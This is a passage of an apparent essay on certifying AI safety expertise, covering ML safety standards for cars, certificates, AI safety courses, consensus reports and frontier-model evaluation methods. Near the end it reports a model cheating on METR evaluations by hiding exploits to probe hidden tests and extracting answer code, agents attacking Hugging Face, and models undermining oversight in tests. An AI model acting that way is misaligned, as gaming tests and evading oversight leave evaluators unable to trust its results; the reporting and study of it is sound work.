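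UL 4600 is a US standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The third edition added self-driving trucks (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). In June 2026, a catalogue entry for UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) still listed that edition as the most recent.

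*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes initial guidance from the European aviation regulator EASA that covers only applications in which machine learning assists a human.

These documents agree that hazards should be treated at the level of the whole product, and that engineers should test whether a model handles unfamiliar inputs and justify their safety claims. They agree more on technical content than the governance and auditor certificates do. But *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, which rates ISO/PAS 8800 as the most comprehensive of the standards on machine learning, concludes that these standards don't fully cover the weaknesses of neural networks.

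### Pedestrian detection, stage by stage

AMLAS, the method in the guidance by Hawkins and colleagues, is detailed enough to show which parts of this work an exam could test. Engineers follow it during the development of a machine learning component to build a safety case. Its six stages produce 34 pieces of evidence, by the count in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). Many examples in the guidance concern a car that must detect pedestrians at a crossing.

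The first stage, scoping, gives the component its share of the car's safety requirements. For example, from 50 metres away it must identify pedestrians who are "on or close to the crossing" and locate them correctly. An examiner can check whether the engineers have described the car, its surroundings and the component, and whether the requirement addresses a known hazard. How much risk is acceptable is a matter of judgement, and AMLAS takes the answer from existing systems, other standards or the views of experts and users.

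**Safety requirements.** Engineers now turn the requirement into numbers. In one example, the box the model draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10 percent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. If the smallest box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, a box of 43 by 112 fails because its height exceeds 110. In another, the model must identify people in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Any candidate could check a result against that number, but whether 0.93 is high enough depends on the car's speed, brakes and other sensors. Engineers use expert reviews and simulations to decide.

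A single accuracy figure also counts all errors equally. Hawkins and colleagues point out that misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than misreading it as 30.

**Data.** The team collects separate sets of images for development, internal tests and final verification, and checks them for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. For a model that reads road signs, Hawkins and colleagues use seven categories for time of day, seven for weather and eight for how much of the sign is hidden. The same categories would give 392 combinations for pedestrians, and a candidate with a spreadsheet could find the ones without any images. Deciding which gaps matter takes judgement. The team can't fill some of them, because it can't safely film a young child crossing in front of a fast car.

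Developers train several candidate models, test them and log the reasons for their decisions. An examiner can easily check whether any test images ended up in the training data, which would make the results unreliable. Choosing between models that all pass is harder, because one may be better at recognising pedestrians and another at recognising cyclists, and the right choice may be different in a city than on country roads.

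To verify the chosen model, people who are sufficiently independent of the developers test it on images the developers have never seen. They must check every requirement with at least one test or mathematical proof. Suppose the model gets 930 of 1,000 images right. Its observed accuracy is exactly 93 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 91 to 94 percent. The engineers should decide beforehand whether the requirement applies to the observed figure or to the lower limit, because that can determine whether the model passes.

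Proofs also leave room for judgement. Engineers can sometimes prove that a network will classify an image the same way as long as no pixel value changes by more than 0.06, but this doesn't establish how the network will perform in the rain.

In deployment, the final stage, engineers put the model into the car and test the two together. In one example, the car decides whether a pedestrian is present by the majority of several consecutive camera frames. If the model were right in 80 percent of frames and its errors were independent, a majority of five frames would be right 94 percent of the time. But errors can be correlated, because a pedestrian whose dark clothes cause an error in one frame is wearing the same clothes in the next. If the model always made the same error in all five frames, the majority would be right only 80 percent of the time. Engineers have to test on real roads to find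 out how correlated the errors are.

The car must also monitor whether the engineers' assumptions still hold. If they assumed daylight, the car measures the light and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark. Somebody has to judge whether a driver who hasn't been paying attention can take over in time.

A multiple-choice exam could therefore cover a fair amount of AMLAS, but mostly the parts that come after the difficult decisions. AMLAS requires engineers to justify many of those decisions in writing, for example by explaining why a set of images is good enough despite its gaps. An assessor could ask candidates to write such a justification, or to find the weak point in someone else's. Experienced assessors would probably agree on the worst answers, but it would take a trial to find out how often they agree on the rest.

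### Personal certificates

Engineers can already get personal certificates in functional safety. TÜV Rheinland's FS Engineer certificate requires an engineering degree or, for some courses, equivalent responsibilities at work. Candidates must also have at least three years of practical experience in functional safety, attend a complete course and pass its exam. The certificate lasts five years. For the first renewal, holders submit an employer's letter and a record of their projects, and for the second they retake the exam. The higher certificate, FS Expert, requires ten years of experience and participation in committees on safety standards.

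This is much stronger evidence of competence than the AIGP or the Trusted AI Safety Expert certificate, because it combines an exam with years of supervised or documented work. But neither of TÜV Rheinland's lists of subject areas includes AI. Most of the older schemes' subjects don't cover it either, although TÜV NORD's *Guideline for the Certification Scheme of Persons* covers ISO 21448, the standard on systems that work as designed but aren't good enough.

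The testing company UL Solutions offers a certificate on machine learning in autonomous vehicles. UL Solutions (2024) expects participants to know ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and to have either taken its foundation course in AI or developed machine learning models. Participants take a two-hour exam on the third morning of the course. The certificate is valid for three years.

Few people seem to hold this certificate. *UL Certified Autonomy Safety Professionals and eXperts*, a UL Solutions register from July 2025, lists certificates numbered as high as 1026 that expire in June 2028. If the company numbers them from 1001, it had certified about 26 people in machine learning at this level. That leaves few certified people to set a pass mark or review the questions.

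The exam closest to the subject of AMLAS is for *Data Scientist Specialized in Assuring Safety*, a certificate from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. Its 12 topics include the basics of safety engineering and machine learning, the relevant standards, and safety measures for specification, design, testing, analysis and data. Two topics cover assurance cases, a broader category that includes safety cases. Fraunhofer follows ISO/IEC 17024 but isn't accredited for this certificate, and it lists no experience requirement. Much of what holders are expected to gain is knowledge or an overview, but they should also be able to apply assurance cases.

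An employer can find engineers with certified experience in functional safety, or people who have passed an exam on the safety of machine learning, but none of these certificates guarantees both. This may simply be because the field is young. ISO/PAS 8800 is less than two years old, so nobody could have ten years of experience with it.

Companies can also have their work under ISO/PAS 8800 certified. Automotive World's *Geely Auto awarded first global ISO/PAS 8800:2024 AI safety certification* reports on a certificate for the Chinese carmaker's safety process. TÜV Rheinland (2026) issued its first ISO/PAS 8800 certificate in August, for the management processes at a development centre of Dongfeng, another Chinese carmaker. Like ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, both cover processes and don't show how well any particular car detects pedestrians.

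### Whether the standards reduce harm

Hawkins and colleagues published AMLAS in 2021, before they had validated it, and planned to do so over the following months by applying it to case studies in different domains. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* applies AMLAS to an emergency braking system for pedestrians, and is useful evidence that other engineers can use the method to build a safety case. But a safety case for one system can't show whether cars developed with AMLAS hit fewer people.

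To find out whether following the standards reduces accidents, researchers would have to compare accident rates between manufacturers that follow them and those that don't. The certificates for Geely and Dongfeng are too recent for cars developed under them to have much of an accident record.

Measuring the rate of rare accidents takes a lot of driving. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet with the same rate would have a 5 percent chance of driving 300 million miles without one, so it would take about that many miles with no fatal crash to show with 95 percent confidence that the fleet is safer. An update to the model could make much of that evidence out of date. This is a good reason to rely on process and argument in the meantime, but a bad method could remain in use for years before there was enough accident data to detect the problem.

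There is better evidence for some individual practices. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which a model for retinal images made 30 percent fewer errors after the researchers had three specialists discuss each image until they agreed on a label, instead of taking a majority vote. Part of the improvement may come from testing the model against more accurate labels, but wrong labels are clearly a problem either way. Hawkins and colleagues also mention a DeepMind model for predicting kidney failure, for which 93.6 percent of the training data came from men. A check for balance would have caught this before the model was used on any women.

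Supporters can add that functional safety has a long history in conventional electronics. That history makes it reasonable to teach the methods now, but it supports the new parts on machine learning less strongly, because the older methods rely on a specification that learned components don't have.

### General-purpose models

AMLAS starts from a fixed product in a defined environment, and Hawkins and colleagues consider safety meaningful only within that context. A general-purpose model has no such context. The same model may write software for one person, explain a diagnosis to another and help a third with a chemistry problem. Its developer can't list the relevant conditions the way a car engineer lists weather and light, so nobody can check whether the test data is complete. A requirement such as "an accuracy of at least 0.93" has no meaning until someone specifies the task.

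Hostile users also search for inputs that make a chatbot fail, whereas fog makes pedestrians harder to see without targeting the detector's weaknesses. A low failure rate on typical inputs is therefore much less reassuring for a chatbot than for a car. A general-purpose model with access to a computer can also cause harm in ways that never appeared in the hazard analysis, while a pedestrian detector can do little except draw boxes.

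Still, some of the engineering carries over. Under AMLAS, developers don't see the verification data, because they could otherwise adjust a model to pass those examples. Language model evaluations have the same problem when test questions appear in the training data, and withholding the questions helps there too. Conventional safeguards around an AI system, the second arrangement in TR 5469, also work without a complete account of what the model might do. If a model can make payments, ordinary software can block every payment above $100, whatever caused the model to attempt it. BSI says the planned ISO/IEC TS 22440 will apply to all types of AI unless it specifies otherwise. Safety researchers have also adapted safety cases to frontier models.

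The case for carrying the methods over is strongest when a general-purpose model is part of a product with a stated use. Suppose a hospital uses one to sort referral letters into urgent and routine. The hospital can identify the main hazard, which is the model marking an urgent case as routine, and compare how often the model and its doctors make that error. In an eye-care example from Hawkins and colleagues, a specialised model made it 13 times and one of the human specialists made it 20 times on the same cases. The hospital can also limit the model to sorting letters and have a nurse check the routine pile.

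But the hospital would have trouble with the data and learning stages of AMLAS, because it didn't train the model. It has no record of how the developer chose the data or why the developer chose this model over others, and it can't be sure that the training set contained nothing similar to its test letters. The supplier may also replace the model, and the hospital would then have to repeat its tests. The developer has the missing records but doesn't know about the hospital's letters, its patients or the nurse. Neither can write a complete safety case unless they share what they know.

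## AI safety textbooks, courses and consensus reports

SWEBOK's editors could recruit as advisers the people who had written three best-selling textbooks, because universities had been teaching software engineering for years. AI safety now has textbooks and courses too. If their writers had independently chosen the same material, that would be good evidence of agreed content, even without a job analysis.

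### What newcomers learn

*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) is a 603-page textbook that requires no prior study of AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, wrote it to bring together fragmented knowledge about AI risk. He drew on engineering, economics, biology and philosophy.

BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is a free 30-hour online course for people who know roughly how developers train language models. Participants read on their own and then discuss the material with about eight others and an expert. BlueDot, a London non-profit, says it has trained more than 10,000 people across its courses since 2022.

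The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) is a full-time programme of four to five weeks in London, with about 30 places for people who can already program. Its ninth run began on October 5, 2026. Participants write code in pairs, often to reproduce the results of a published paper.

The table compares the chapters, units and weeks each gives to the main topics. Interpretability means working out what happens inside a model, and control means limiting the harm a model could do even if its training has failed.

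| Topic | Hendrycks | BlueDot Impact | ARENA |
|---|---|---|---|
| How modern AI works | A chapter | Separate two-hour course | Optional week |
| Misuse, AI races and other risks to society | Opening chapter | Separate strategy course | Threat modelling only |
| Training models to behave well | Part of a chapter, mostly on how it fails | A unit | A week on reinforcement learning |
| Interpretability | Part of a chapter | A unit | A week |
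| Evaluations | No chapter | A unit | A week |
| Control | No chapter | Part of a unit | Optional part of the evaluations week |
| Safety engineering | A chapter | No unit | No week |
| Game theory and international relations | Covered at length | No unit | No week |

A book and two courses all cover how training can go wrong and how hard it is to see inside a neural network. They sometimes use different names for the same or related concepts. For example, a model may learn to score well on what its developers measure without doing what they wanted. The web page for the Center for AI Safety's book *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* calls this proxy gaming. BlueDot's 2023 course called a closely related problem reward misspecification, according to a participant's notes, *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*. *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), the syllabus of the MIT student group MAIA, puts it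 under outer alignment.

An exam could easily include reward hacking. A question might describe a cleaning robot that earns points whenever its camera detects no dust and has learned to cover the lens. Anyone who had taken one of these courses should recognise the problem, and the answer is unlikely to change. Preventing the same problem in a model that writes software is much harder, and the courses teach several partial methods for doing so.

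Among these sources, only Hendrycks's textbook has a chapter on safety engineering. Someone could finish BlueDot's course and ARENA without doing a hazard analysis, which car safety engineers learn early. This is a strange gap in training for safety work. Functional safety engineers have the opposite gap, since many of their certificates don't cover machine learning.

Courses also differ in how deeply they cover the same topics. BlueDot Impact's *The technical challenge with AI* lists about two and a half hours of individual study on interpretability, while ARENA gives it a week of programming. In BlueDot's unit on evaluations, learners choose Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta and spend an hour on how that company tests its models for safety. This is a sensible way to teach current practice, but an examiner couldn't ask the whole class about the same procedure. Civil engineering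 students, by contrast, learn methods of calculating loads that aren't specific to one company.

### Shared origins

The overlap between courses is also weaker evidence than it looks, because some of them derive from the same syllabus. *AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024) is an online textbook from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA). It adapts a seminar that is an accredited course at two of France's écoles normales supérieures. According to the project's page on the funding site Manifund, the seminar's original syllabus was "loosely inspired" by AI Safety Fundamentals, the name BlueDot used for its courses and the MIT reading group still uses.

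BlueDot Impact encourages other groups to reuse its courses. Its *Running versions of our courses* allows them to copy and adapt the reading lists, exercises and session plans, provided they give credit and don't resell the materials or use BlueDot's brand. Free copying is probably the quickest way to spread a new subject. But if ten universities teach the same six topics because they all started from one reading list, their agreement is much weaker evidence of consensus than if they had chosen the topics independently.

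Courses and textbooks outline the field differently depending on where they start. *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), which introduces a course, gives measurement and scale as its two main concerns, on the grounds that developers have repeatedly improved whatever they could measure. Hendrycks begins with threats to society, and ARENA begins with the code for a neural network. All of these are reasonable, but a committee turning them into an exam blueprint would disagree about how much weight to give each topic.

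### How quickly the courses change

In early 2023, BlueDot's alignment course had weeks on reward misspecification, goal misgeneralisation (when a model learns the wrong goal from good training data), two kinds of scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise models that do work they can't easily check) and interpretability. In the final week, participants read about either governance or agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how ideal agents reason. Only interpretability still has its own unit. Evaluations now have one too, scalable oversight is taught as one technique among several, and governance has moved to a separate course.

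The course therefore changed most of its structure in about three years, well within one revision cycle of an engineering exam. BlueDot Impact said in 2025 that it had rethought its courses after OpenAI announced o3, a model whose results in coding and mathematics surprised even experts. A new model can change which concepts a practitioner needs most without making the old ones false.

ARENA's material changes even faster. After the run that ended in February 2026, its staff wrote that the best current techniques in AI safety "can become obsolete within a matter of months", and ARENA made its largest expansion so far. The additions, which ARENA's founder Callum McDougall describes in *New ARENA material*, include five sets of exercises on alignment science, each built around recent papers. Three of the five draw directly on a blog run by Anthropic. This is understandable because Anthropic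 publishes a lot of this research, but a professional exam with that much material from one company would be hard to present as the agreed view of the field.

Some of ARENA's content has been stable. Participants in both January and October 2026 had to learn how backpropagation adjusts a network's weights, how to build a small language model and how policy gradients work in reinforcement learning. Engineers will probably need these for years. But these topics come from the neighbouring field of machine learning, and someone who wanted to make a model more dangerous would need them too. The stable part of the lead auditor exams, audit procedure, also came from a neighbouring field.

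Textbooks change more slowly. Hendrycks posted two versions of his textbook in November 2024, two weeks apart, and the book also has a print edition. CeSIA was regularly adding chapters to the Atlas when it estimated that the book was about half finished.

### How the courses assess people

BlueDot Impact has an attendance policy and issues certificates of completion, but it lists no exam. Its technical course ends with a one-page plan for what the participant will do next. CeSIA offers certificates with courses based on the Atlas. To earn one, participants must typically attend at least 80 percent of the sessions, read the textbook, join in the discussions and submit a final project. The MIT group sets no work outside its weekly meetings.

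The course based on Hendrycks's book ends with four weeks of project work. According to *Featured Projects*, the best projects from spring and summer 2025 included a way to detect when an attacker has taken over a system of several AI agents, a rubric for judging how far to trust a benchmark, and a study of whether China will centralise its computing power. An experienced teacher can recognise good work in all three, but no single marking scheme would fit them, and whoever wrote the China study may know nothing about attacks on agents.

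ARENA tests people most strictly when they apply, with a coding test and an interview. In the run that ended in June 2026, 571 people applied and 26 finished. At the end, ARENA asks participants to rate their own skills out of ten. Their average rating rose from 3.7 to 7.3 for evaluations and from 3.0 to 6.0 for reinforcement learning. People naturally feel more confident after five weeks on a subject, so these figures can't establish that the programme taught them a great deal, though it may well have. Looking back, roughly equal numbers of the previous group thought their first ratings had been too high, too low and about right.

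ARENA could replace some of its participants' self-ratings with test results. Participants rated their confidence in building an agent with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, at 2.9 before the course and 7.6 after. An examiner could ask them to build one and see whether it learns. McDougall's exercises already come with automatic tests of the functions that learners write, so the marking would take little work.

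One of his exercises requires more than writing working code. It gives learners a failed experiment in steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity, and asks what went wrong. This suits an exam because the examiner can plant the fault and so knows the answer. A candidate who finds it has shown some of the scepticism that evaluators need, which a multiple-choice question on the definition of steering would not test. However, examiners can plant only faults they already understand.

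McDougall also raises a problem that SWEBOK's editors never had, which is how much code learners should write without AI. Earlier versions of ARENA recommended doing the exercises without an AI coding assistant. He now leans toward recommending that more people use language models to get through the material faster and complete only selected exercises themselves. Examiners would have to decide whether writing code unaided is still part of the job.

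### The consensus reports

Two international documents come closer than any course to representing the views of the field. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by 29 national governments, reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI, including its risks and the methods for managing them. Its latest edition came out in February 2026. The Singapore Consensus, first written in 2025, draws on that report to set out what researchers should work on next.

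*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) started from research proposals in the International AI Safety Report and similar documents. Casper and Mindermann led the writing of the current version with Oskar Galeev. The writers sent a draft to a steering committee and to everyone attending a conference in Singapore in May 2026, then revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and people from government institutes and universities.

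This is an impressive range, especially for companies and countries that compete with each other. But the process for agreeing on knowledge was narrower than SWEBOK's public review. The contributors were also conference participants, and the writers were looking for broad agreement, so the text could easily omit sharp disputes.

Most importantly, the contributors agreed on priorities for research. Experts can agree that a question is urgent because none of them knows the answer. The document does contain some findings that Casper and Mindermann treat as established, and it helps to separate them from the questions:

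| Subject | Treated as established | Still a research question |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | The worst behaviour found in tests is a lower bound on the worst possible | How to rule out a harmful capability |
| Outside audits | Deeper access to a model allows more thorough scrutiny | How much access each kind of evaluation needs |
| Open-weight models, which anyone can download | Users can remove most safeguards; filtering the training data is the hardest to undo | How to make a model reliably unlearn something dangerous |
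| Loss of control | Models have undermined oversight in some test scenarios | How likely this is outside tests, and where to set red lines |
| Sexual abuse images | The science is comparatively mature | How to make safeguards survive later changes to a model |

An examiner could draw decent questions from the middle column. For example, a candidate should know that a week of testing that finds no usable help with weapons doesn't prove the model can't provide any. But several of these findings are about the limits of current methods. Practitioners can learn from them what not to claim, which is valuable, but not how to make the model safe.

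Casper and Mindermann call the evaluation of AI an "emerging science and immature field" and describe the assessment of loss-of-control risk as more a matter of prediction than an empirical science. On safeguards, they write that current science "does not adequately cover some severe risks", but also that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. If that is right, some knowledge already meets the third test, evidence that it improves safety. Their claim is an informed judgement, though, which is weaker than measured evidence.

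Inconsistent vocabulary is a smaller obstacle, but it affects definitions, which are usually the easiest thing to examine. According to a note below the Consensus's glossary, authors have used "a variety of non-equivalent definitions", and the glossary's own apply only within the document. The glossary defines control as monitoring a finished system and intervening where necessary. Many safety researchers use "AI control" more narrowly, for measures that should work even if the model is actively trying to defeat them. An exam question about the meaning of "control" would therefore need to name the source.

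A companion report on AI agents contains more material that could be examined. It sets out ten principles, including least privilege, auditability and interruptibility. Under least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions that its task requires. An examiner could ask whether an agent that summarises a manager's email should be able to send messages, and any competent engineer would say no. The answer is probably so clear because computer security had this rule long before language models. Casper and Mindermann say that other principles, especially those for systems of many agents, are still a subject of research.

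The Consensus covers technical research on general-purpose AI and excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars, so it can't supply exam material on the part of AI safety engineering with the most detailed standards. Its framework has also changed once already. The first edition had three broad areas of research, and the second added a fourth, society's ability to withstand AI failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention wasn't enough.

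### Does the field need a paradigm first?

People who agree on research priorities can still disagree about what would work. Before redesigning its courses, BlueDot Impact interviewed more than 50 people it considered experts in AI safety. Their preferred strategies ranged from central government control of AI training to fully decentralised training combined with a more resilient society. Interviewees tended to favour control if they worried most about criminals and terrorists, and decentralisation if they worried most about concentrated power. BlueDot chose the interviewees and its summary gives no counts, so the interviews show the range of views but not how common each one is.

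BlueDot dealt with the disagreement by teaching defence in depth, in which several independent layers of protection back each other up. This works well for a course because people with opposing strategies can each find a layer that fits their own. BlueDot concedes that these people will "disagree fiercely" about what counts as dangerous in each layer, which an evaluator has to decide before recommending a release.

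Some alignment researchers say that the field is pre-paradigmatic. The idea comes from Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, who argued that a mature science has a paradigm, a shared set of problems, methods and model solutions. Before a field has one, rival schools argue about the foundations, and each has to justify its approach from the beginning. If AI safety is in that state, an exam would test whether candidates follow a particular school, much as Fowler feared that SWEBOK would favour one way of building software.

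There is good evidence that AI safety lacks the settled body of knowledge of a mature field. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* organises about 800 links into lists of research agendas, with the standing criticisms of each and a record of work that didn't succeed. A new civil engineer can learn beam theory without a comparable guide to its criticisms. Kuhn observed that students of a mature science learn mainly from textbooks, whereas ARENA's participants spend much of their time on papers from the past few years.

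However, the description fits some parts of the field better than others. Kuhn thought that students absorb a paradigm largely by working through standard problems, and interpretability now has a few. For example, ARENA has participants reproduce a well-known analysis of how a small language model identifies which person in a sentence receives something. Researchers can agree that someone has done this correctly and still disagree about whether such analyses will ever make a powerful model safe.

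The best reply to the pre-paradigm argument is that engineers have often trained people before their theory was settled. France founded the École des Ponts et Chaussées, a school for bridge and road engineers, in 1747. Claude-Louis Navier didn't publish his theory of how beams bend until 1826, but the school's graduates built useful bridges in the meantime with rules of thumb and practical experience.

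This is a good argument for teaching AI safety now, since courses can be worthwhile without a paradigm. It is a weaker argument for a licensing exam. The French engineers could see which bridges stood, so they had a fair chance of discovering bad rules. AI developers get similar feedback on common failures, such as a chatbot that flatters users or is fooled by a simple trick, but very little on rare disasters. An examiner who fails someone for rejecting a rule also has to be able to defend that rule, whereas a school can teach it as provisional.

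## Evaluating frontier models

Evaluators try to warn AI developers of rare disasters. They give a model tasks in a controlled setting and judge from the results what it might do elsewhere. Some also examine a company's safety procedures, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Developers use the results to decide whether a model needs more safeguards, such as refusing to help with hacking, and whether to postpone its release.

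Evaluators choose a threat or capability, find tasks that measure it, decide which prompts and tools the model gets, score the results, and work out what the score means for risk. They agree most about statistics and record-keeping.

### Statistics and record-keeping

In January 2026 the US standards institute NIST published a draft guide to automated benchmarks, in which software puts a fixed set of questions to a model and scores the answers. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's notice announcing the draft, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". NIST asked readers which of the practices were established and which were still emerging.

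In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators. It builds on NIST's draft, so the two aren't independent evidence of agreement. But all ten members endorsed the same advice despite their different interests, which is broader support than any AI safety course has.

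NAAIMES tells evaluators to report results with a measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval. It is easy to make that interval too narrow. Suppose a model answers 100 questions ten times each and always gets the same 70 right and the other 30 wrong. Its accuracy on those questions is exactly 70 percent. If the questions are a random sample from a larger subject, an approximate 95 percent interval for its accuracy on the whole subject runs from 61 to 79 percent. An evaluator who treated the 1,000 answers as independent would report 67 to 73 percent, which is far too narrow. In a separate report, AI 800-3, NIST distinguishes these two kinds of accuracy and uses 22 frontier models and three benchmarks to show how to estimate uncertainty with a type of regression that statisticians already used in other fields.

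Evaluators should also record a test's settings, including the model version, the company that hosts it, how much reasoning the model was allowed, how random its answers were and whether its safeguards were on. The number of attempts matters a great deal. A model that solves a task on 20 percent of attempts has an 89 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, if the attempts are independent. A company that needs the right result every time would care about the 20 percent success rate, while an attacker who can keep trying would care about the 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

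Evaluators usually adjust their prompts until a model performs well. They must then calculate the final score on questions they didn't use for the adjustments, and NAAIMES calls skipping this step "one of the most common and consequential mistakes". Suppose an evaluator tries 40 prompts on 100 questions, every prompt has a true success rate of 50 percent, and the results are independent. The highest-scoring prompt would get about 61 percent through luck. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests using two to five questions for exploring, 70 to 80 percent of the questions for adjusting the prompts, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent for the final score.

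PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a new programme that tests models on hidden data to keep test questions out of the training data. A model may also find the answers during the test, so evaluators should cut off internet access where a task doesn't need it and read the transcripts for signs of shortcuts.

All of this could go into an exam now. Anyone who understands sampling will say that the evaluator with 40 prompts has overstated the score, and that answer will remain correct. Most of the material comes from statistics and software engineering.

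But the guide covers only a small part of an evaluator's job. NAAIMES leaves out red teaming, tests of AI agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps people do something harmful. It also leaves out how to build an evaluation and interpret the results. It focuses on automated tests partly because new evaluators will probably start with them, so an exam on the guide would mostly test a beginner's work.

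NIST has been cautious about the rest. Its 2025 outline for a broader testing standard, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing*, put specific methods in an appendix because of their "diversity and, in some cases, lack of maturity". In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, asked for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose models. In August 2026 NIST published another draft, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes as a way for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. That suits organisations with different needs, but it gives an examiner fewer standard procedures to ask about.

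### Choosing the threat and the tasks

To find the hacking ability that the firm in the red-teaming example missed, an evaluator would first have to define it. "Hacking" is too vague, because finding a flaw in a program, exploiting it and moving through a network unnoticed are different skills. NAAIMES recommends defining the ability precisely and measuring its component skills separately. It also considers it best practice to agree on the objectives and methods before collecting data, which makes it harder to redefine success afterwards. An examiner could show candidates three definitions and ask which one is precise enough to test.

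Evaluators disagree more about what they should be testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final model before release is not enough. Such tests couldn't have caught incidents like the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because these arose much earlier in development. Apollo also argues that many risks depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to bad behaviour. As an evaluation organisation, Apollo would benefit from wider access, but the Hugging Face attack supports its case.

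Wider evaluations are harder to do well. Anka Reuel, a Stanford PhD candidate who studies them, told NPR that the result has more sources of variation when the subject is a system rather than a model, and more again when it is several agents. She also thinks people haven't yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. An evaluator with a month may have to choose between a narrow question they can answer and a broad one that matters more.

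The tasks must then have construct validity, meaning that they measure the skill in the definition. A multiple-choice quiz on network security has poor construct validity as a test of hacking, because recognising a description of an attack is much easier than carrying one out. Knight and Leveson made a similar objection to multiple-choice exams for software engineers, and it also applies to an exam for evaluators.

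A practice network with real weaknesses would be a better test. Evaluators agree that tasks should resemble real use as far as practical, and that a benchmark is little use for ranking models once the best ones all get nearly full marks. They may disagree on how realistic the network has to be. A company network might have a security team that notices intruders, so a model that breaks into an undefended copy could fail against the real one. But evaluators who add simulated defenders have to decide how good those defenders should be.

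### Prompts, tools and scoring

A poor prompt or a missing tool can make a model look much weaker than it is. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Nobody disputes that this work is necessary, but it is hard to know when to stop. If a model fails to break into the practice network after a week of adjustments, either it lacks the ability or the evaluators haven't found the right prompt. Another week might settle it, but would mean paying for more time and computing power.

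Evaluators can also either give every model the same prompt or find the best prompt for each. Using the same prompt makes comparison simpler, but that prompt may suit one model better. NAAIMES says the choice depends on the purpose of the test. It also considers it an open research question whether versions of an evaluation that use fewer resources count as good practice. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) points to a French member institute's advice that evaluators with limited resources start with what matters for the decision. This advice is sensible, but two evaluators could follow it and still run different tests.

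Scoring is easy when a task has a definite result, such as whether the model read a protected file. For long written answers, evaluators often use another language model as the judge. They agree that its scores should be checked against human scores on a representative sample, but the investigation of the Hugging Face attack showed that this doesn't solve every problem.

Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI. They had records of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages to examine. They had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI (TNW, *California is deciding who may verify AI*, 2026). A version of the same model had taken part in the attack. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the AI analysts' output was often missing key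 details, wrong or overconfident (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

The investigators could have estimated the AI reader's accuracy to within five percentage points by checking a random sample of 385 messages by hand, which would take about 13 hours at two minutes each. But if only ten of the 70,000 messages were crucial, the sample would have about a 5 percent chance of including any of them. An AI reader could therefore pass the check and still miss the crucial messages.

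### One model, three time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the 50 percent time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would take, and eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns against confusing it with how long the model can run. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a full day.

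METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer. One way to write such a curve is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply p falls as t increases. When t equals h, p is 50 percent. A hypothetical model with a horizon of eight hours and b equal to 1 would complete 80 percent of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of 32-hour tasks. Candidates could easily calculate this in an exam. But evaluators estimate the horizon from a record of successes and failures, so it depends on what they count as a success.

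That became a serious problem in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

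| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

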